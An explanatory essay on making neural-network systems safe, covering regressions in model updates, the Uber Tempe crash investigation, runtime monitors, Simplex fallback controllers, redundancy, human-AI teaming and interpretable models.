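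In the ResNet update, averaging the outputs of 16 networks for both the old and the new version reduced negative flips to 1.64%. But Yan and colleagues consider this impractical for large systems because it requires running 16 networks instead of one.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that needs less computation, for models retrained on additional data. It sets every weight to a value between its old and new values. For example, if a weight was 0.4 and is now 0.8, the halfway point is 0.6. In experiments, this reduced negative flips without giving up the new model's accuracy, and the result is a single network that takes no more computation to run. MUSCLE trains a small add-on, called an adapter, to make a new language model more compatible with the old one. This also reduced negative flips while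 keeping most of the new model's gains.

A company can also keep the old model and send it the cases that the new one is likely to break. Sheng and Lu tested several signals for predicting those cases, including the new model's confidence in its answer and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while changes in probability helped more often with harder mathematics and programming. No single signal worked best for every update. Sheng and Lu describe their fallback system as a proof of concept.

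None of these methods explains why a particular case broke. They reduce the number of regressions, but engineers still need to check that the remaining ones are tolerable. An update that breaks 7 cases can be worse than one that breaks 16 if one of the 7 involves a child running into the road.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An automated system was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had access to the system's recorded data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs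 what the system registered:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
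| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the woman in time but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted that she would cross. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, the system stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path whenever the object's classification changed, so it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It assumed that an object labelled "other" was stationary, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally travel along it.

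At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking by one second because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. By then, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its designers had not allowed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. Instead, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

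Investigators could explain all of these rules, and Uber could change them. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash. The Board named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to guard against their complacency contributed. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and about five months earlier it had reduced the crew from two people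 to one. The Board's other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### What the investigation left unexplained

The records show when each classification changed, but not what in the sensor data caused the system to classify her as "vehicle", then "other", then "bicycle". The factual report links the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk and a design that made no provision for jaywalkers. The final report treats the design and the misclassification as separate problems. It says that the system could identify pedestrians but did not account for them crossing away from a crosswalk, and that in this case it also failed to identify one. About the misclassification, it says only that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system.

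The classifier's opacity may have mattered here. If the classifier had been a readable program, investigators might have found the condition that the woman and her bicycle failed to meet, and engineers could have looked for other people who would also fail it. The NTSB mentions that the system relied on machine learning but does not describe how the classifier worked internally, so readers cannot tell from its account how much opacity contributed.

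Engineers could have found the more dangerous weakness without examining the classifier's internals, either by replaying recorded drives and counting how often an object's label changed, or by testing how a label change affected the path prediction. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside a crosswalk. A requirement to predict the path of any moving object, whatever its label, would have addressed the problem even with an unreliable classifier.

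After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for jaywalkers. Uber also removed the one-second delay, permitted hard braking to reduce an impact, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. This is good evidence that the new software would have handled the same situation. But Uber ran the simulation itself, the software contained other changes, and one replay does not show how the software would classify somebody pushing a pram or a shopping trolley.

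### What official findings blame

The NTSB did not name opacity as a cause in any of its 19 findings on the Tempe crash, and none of its six recommendations was for an explainable network. It recommended safety assessments, a review of applications to test automated cars, and a proper safety management system at Uber. The Board also referred to two earlier crashes involving partially automated cars, in Williston, Florida (2016) and Culver City, California (2018). Their probable causes included driver inattention and overreliance on the automation.

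In May 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, recalled about 1,200 vehicles because they could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 because they could drive past stopped school buses. In both cases the remedy was a software update, and the stated defect was the car's behaviour, not the opacity of a network. Outsiders cannot tell from such an update whether the engineers changed a written rule, retrained a network or did both.

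The strongest documented causes in Tempe are therefore poor requirements, the removal of safeguards and poor supervision. Opacity may have contributed to the classification failure, but nobody has shown that it caused the death. Official findings may understate its role, because investigators who cannot establish why a network misclassified something can report little beyond the misclassification itself.

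## Designing a system around a network that cannot be explained

In Tempe, Uber's unreliable classifier would have mattered less if the rules around it had been better. Engineers can make the safety argument depend less on a network by restricting the conditions in which it operates, or by letting a component they understand overrule it.

### Limiting the operating conditions

The simplest measure is to narrow the operational design domain. Suppose a manufacturer finds that its pedestrian detector often misses people in the rain, and doesn't know why. It can allow the car to drive itself only in dry weather, and hand control back to the driver when the wipers' rain sensor detects rain.

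A speed limit also makes the network's task easier. With the friction and half-second delay assumed in the detector's safety case, a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 9 metres from 30 km/h. At the lower speed, the detector doesn't have to recognise pedestrians until they are closer and fill more of the picture. This helps regardless of why it has trouble with distant pedestrians.

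Engineers have to state the limits in terms of conditions they can measure, which may not be the conditions that cause the network to fail. If umbrellas caused the missed detections, the rule about rain would prevent most of them, but the car could still fail to detect somebody with a parasol on a sunny day.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested operating limits on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The limits included a distance of at most 3 nautical miles, a descent angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, and a roll of at most 10 degrees. Navigation sensors could check all of these without the network.

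The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Applying the limits excluded about a fifth of the images, but the network was still wrong on 19.6% of the rest. The limits were therefore poor predictors of its errors here, though they remain useful because the developers' evidence applies only within them.

### Monitors that reject doubtful inputs

A runtime monitor checks a network's inputs or outputs during use and rejects those that look doubtful. An *out-of-distribution detector* is a monitor that checks for inputs unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues built one that measured each picture's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It rejected a picture if any of these measurements was more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

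Another of their monitors recorded the values inside the network that accompanied correct detections, drew boxes around groups of them, and rejected any detection whose values fell outside every box. For example, if correct detections always produced a value between 2 and 7 at some unit, the monitor would reject a detection that produced a 9, even if nobody knew what the unit represented.

| Monitor | Errors remaining, as a share of all images | Correct results rejected, as a share of all images | Error rate among accepted images |
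|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The last column, calculated from the published figures, is less encouraging than the others. The three monitors together roughly halved the errors, but mainly by rejecting 40.8% of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left errors on about 12% of all images. According to *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a good monitor should increase safety without making the system less available, and none of these does. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors for illustration and counted a runway as found only if the network located it precisely, so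 more refined monitors may do better.

The out-of-distribution detector rejected many more images when they were deliberately degraded, though not always helpfully. With strong defocus blur, the network was wrong on 61.6% of the images and the detector rejected them all. In the thickest simulated fog, it rejected about 95% of the images, although the network was right on about 71%. It caught only about 16% of the errors caused by a medium level of frosted-glass blur.

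A monitor can also learn to predict a particular network's mistakes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares values inside an object detector with the output of DINO, a general-purpose image network. The monitor was trained on images labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone. Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the test images. With the monitor set to wrongly reject 5% of safe images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images.

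Three standard out-of-distribution detectors raised this figure only to about 65%, probably because many misses occur in pictures that look ordinary. On unfamiliar material such as cartoons, tattoos and bad weather, the learned monitor averaged 34.2%, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. The paper's conclusion claims about 85% for unfamiliar pictures too, but its detailed results contradict this.

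Even a 5% false-alarm rate may be too high. At that rate, a monitor that checks ten camera images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers could wait for several alarms in a row, but this would delay the response to a real problem. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can cause unnecessary shutdowns or lead operators to ignore alerts. It also reports that a less rigorous pilot test would have exaggerated one benefit of its method about tenfold, so a buyer should ask how a supplier tested its monitor.

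False alarms do less harm when nobody has to act immediately. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes one such case, in which a gradual change in the inputs triggers retraining and an update of the safety case.

### A simple controller that can take over

When a monitor rejects an output, something else has to control the machine. In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller, which may be a neural network, is normally in control. A simpler safety controller serves as a backup, and switching logic switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

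Suppose a network controls the speed of a driverless shuttle travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The safety controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, so the shuttle needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The switching logic checks the situation ten times a second, and the motor cannot accelerate the shuttle at more than 3 metres per second squared.

In the worst case, the network could raise the shuttle's speed to 20.3 metres per second before the next check, and the shuttle would travel 2 metres in that time. Stopping from that speed would take 20.3²/(2 × 5), or 41.2 metres. The logic must therefore hand control to the safety controller if the obstacle is less than 43.2 metres away. Otherwise, the shuttle will still be able to stop after the next check whatever the network outputs, and engineers can show this without analysing the network's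 weights.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a design that separates the network's capability from its authority. The network can propose any action, but a check determines which actions it can take.

The switching logic is the hardest part to design. For a more complicated machine, the logic may have to calculate every state the machine could reach in the next moment. If it switches too early, the neural network is rarely in control. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested one method on a model of a microgrid, a small local power grid. The system switched only shortly before a safety violation became unavoidable.

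The traditional design also requires engineers to prove beforehand that the safety controller is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an alternative in which the system keeps its most recently calculated safe trajectory and can return to it at any time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) likewise replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks provably avoided collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, even though they occasionally gave unsafe commands.

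*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that the safety controller traditionally stays in control permanently once it has taken over. The version it proposes can return control to the network and retrain it during operation to correct the behaviour that caused the switch. Retraining normally makes earlier test results unreliable, but the safety guarantee in this design does not depend on those results.

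The shuttle's guarantee depends on its brakes and on a correct measurement of the distance. If a neural network estimates that distance from camera images and misses a pedestrian, the safety controller will not act. Simplex is therefore better suited to a network that controls a machine than to one that perceives its surroundings.

### Independent channels and shared mistakes

Engineers often guard against a failed component by installing several. If each of m identical components works with probability R, and they fail independently, the probability that at least one works is

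1 − (1 − R)ᵐ

Madachy, in INCOSE's 2026 special issue, applies this formula to a ship's three generators. Each has a 5.8% chance of failing during a five-day mission, so the chance that all three fail is 0.02%. But contaminated fuel could stop all of them at once, and the formula would not apply.

Networks can also share a weakness. Suppose two camera networks each miss half of the pedestrians in dark clothes at night, who make up 2% of encounters, and one in 1,000 of the others. Each network misses about 1.1% of pedestrians overall. If the misses were independent across all encounters, both networks would miss the same person in about one encounter in 8,000. But both miss a pedestrian in dark clothes in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 of encounters, or one in 200. Training the second network with another random seed would probably not help much, since networks trained on similar data tend to fail on the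 same cases.

Channels that work on different principles should share fewer weaknesses. Radar, for example, does not need light. Dario and colleagues point out that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to deep networks, so a dissimilar channel usually needs a different sensor. Even then, a parked van could hide a child from both the camera and the radar.

Engineers also have to choose what the car does when the channels disagree. If it brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian, fewer pedestrians go undetected, but the car also brakes for both channels' false alarms. Engineers should measure how often both channels miss the same pedestrian instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

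### Leaving calculations to verified tools

A language model that helps engineers can make plausible-looking arithmetic mistakes. Madachy proposes leaving the arithmetic to a verified program. The model interprets the request, turns it into inputs for the program and presents the results. Identical inputs always give the same answer, and the user receives a link for rerunning the calculation.

In one demonstration, the user asked for the five-day reliability of a marine power plant with three Caterpillar diesel generators. The program needed the average running time between failures, which the user had not supplied. The assistant used 2,000 hours, identified this as an assumption, and returned a system reliability of 99.98%.

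The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends on the assumed number of hours. If the true figure were 1,000 hours, the chance of losing all three generators would be 0.14%, about seven times as high. Delegating the calculation therefore makes the inputs, rather than the arithmetic, the main source of risk.

The risk is greater when the assistant supplies more of the inputs. In another demonstration, the user gave the number of requirements in a naval project and asked for a realistic profile. The assistant chose most of the other inputs, including the number of interfaces and the quality of the team, and the program returned a cost of $2,157,130. Unless somebody checks the inputs, the estimate is not reliable to anywhere near that precision.

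In Madachy's design, the user confirms the inputs before the program runs, which is a sensible safeguard if the user knows enough to correct them. The article demonstrates the assistant but does not measure how often it misinterprets a request. The assistant's instructions forbid the model to calculate results itself, but engineers should check the log to confirm that it called the program.

### Pairing people with a brittle network

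A person can also act as the safeguard. Singh and Szajnfarber, in the same INCOSE issue, used the minefield simulation from the Trusted AI Challenge to test how different ways of dividing the work cope with change. In the simulation, either a person or an AI judges whether the road ahead of the vehicle is clear. They combined seven ways of making that judgement with three ways of choosing a detour, giving 21 arrangements.

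The researchers assumed that on sandy ground the AI would be right 80–85% of the time and the person 70–80%. On rocky ground, they assumed 55–75% for the AI and 70–85% for the person. To represent fatigue, they slightly reduced the person's accuracy after every decision and made the person more willing to rely on the AI.

One test enlarged the map from 5 by 5 points to 15 by 15, with 5,000 runs for each size, to measure the effect of scale. Another replaced mixed terrain with a single type to measure the effect of a change in environment.

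| Who judges the road | Effect of larger maps | Effect of changed terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | More sensitive, with more mines hit | Among the most robust |
| AI, with a person who approves or redoes its work | More sensitive, with more mines hit | Among the most sensitive |
| AI, which asks a person when unsure | Less sensitive | Among the most sensitive |
| Person, who asks the AI when unsure | Less sensitive | Among the most robust |
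| Person or AI, depending on the terrain | Fairly robust | Highly variable |

Having a person approve the AI's work, a common idea of human oversight, worked poorly under both changes. Dividing the work by terrain lost its advantage when there was only one type of terrain. The most robust arrangements were not always the fastest or the safest, so the best choice depends on how well the designers know where the system will operate.

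These results illustrate a mechanism and do not predict real performance. The simulation assumed that people tire, so it was almost certain to show some harm from longer missions. It also assumed that each judge's estimate of its chance of being right was exact and that a person was always available. Real networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers, which would make it harder to decide when to ask for help. Singh and Szajnfarber recommend testing the whole arrangement of people and AI under changed conditions, which seems right even if real tests rank the arrangements differently from the simulation.

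### Models that people can read

The network remains a black box under all these measures. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that engineers should avoid black boxes in high-stakes uses and build models that people can understand directly.

Rudin argues against relying on post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong in a tenth of cases, users cannot tell which tenth. Explanations can also leave out too much. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

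She also disputes that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results allowed the team to correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. In another example, three rules based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that needs more than 130 factors and is used in American courts.

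The *generalised additive model*, a popular kind of readable model, gives each input its own curve and adds the results: f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … An engineer can plot each curve and compare it with what is known about the machine.

A model that sums one curve per input cannot compute the absolute difference between two wheel speeds, |x₁ − x₂|, from the speeds alone. Its outputs at (3, 1) and (1, 3) must have the same total as its outputs at (1, 1) and (3, 3), because both totals are sums of the same four curve values, but the correct totals are 4 and 0. If an engineer supplies x₁ − x₂ as an input, a single curve is enough. Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to data with meaningful features such as x₁ − x₂.

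For tables of data, the evidence largely supports her. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks, particularly on small datasets, but lose accuracy where many inputs interact. It adds that boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees and are harder to read than a single one, generally outperform deep networks on tables. An engineer with a table of sensor readings may therefore have no reason to use a deep network.

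*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. In its creators' tests, the network outperformed older interpretable models on nearly all datasets and came close to black-box models. This suggests that the older models gave up some accuracy, but not that interpretability required them to. Interpretable models can also take more work to produce. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train.

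A model designed to be readable may still be hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that additive models with terms for pairs of inputs can learn surfaces too irregular for practitioners to check against their own knowledge. Restricting each surface to a simple bell shape gave accuracy comparable to that of standard additive models on six datasets, and close to that of the models with irregular surfaces.

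The case for interpretable models is much weaker for images. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains there and that interpretability is harder to define. She claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. For example, a network can classify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures. An engineer can see which pictures the network matched, but a deep network still calculates how similar they are.

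Extracting readable control rules from a network also typically sacrifices the performance that was the reason for using one, according to *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026). Temel's alternative keeps the network for perception and logs the decisions made from its output. When a simulated robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away, the log recorded that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. The log was complete enough to reconstruct 98.1% of 500 decisions, but Temel had set the rates of logging failures, so this figure mostly reflects those settings.

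Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations also applies less to a system like the shuttle, whose guarantee doesn't rely on an explanation. Her advice is most persuasive for pump monitors and other models that use a modest number of meaningful readings. A camera-based pedestrian detector still needs a deep network and safeguards around it.

### What the safeguards cost

Every safeguard that rejects an output needs a safe alternative to that output. A shuttle can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. If a monitor rejects the runway detector's output during an approach, a pilot can take over or climb away, but an aircraft without a pilot would need another way to land.

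A fallback that works for one vehicle can also fail for a fleet. Waymo has remote staff who guide cars that cannot solve a problem alone. There are normally enough staff because few cars need help at the same time. Singh and Szajnfarber note that this was no longer the case when power cuts in San Francisco stalled many of the cars.

If the monitor is itself a network, engineers have another component they cannot explain. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor takes its inputs from inside the object detector, so retraining the detector would probably mean retraining and retesting the monitor. It also has to run a large image network alongside the detector, which adds a delay they have not yet measured. They warn that somebody could design an image to fool both networks.

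Cautious limits reduce performance too. The shuttle's limit assumed dry-road braking of 5 metres per second squared. If engineers assume 2 to allow for ice, the safety controller has to take over 105 metres from the obstacle instead of 43. A shuttle that can measure distances only up to 43 metres would then have to slow from 72 km/h to about 45 km/h. Because engineers understand how friction affects braking, they can measure it and apply the lower speed only on slippery roads. But if they don't know which conditions make a pedestrian detector fail, they may have to apply the cautious limit everywhere.
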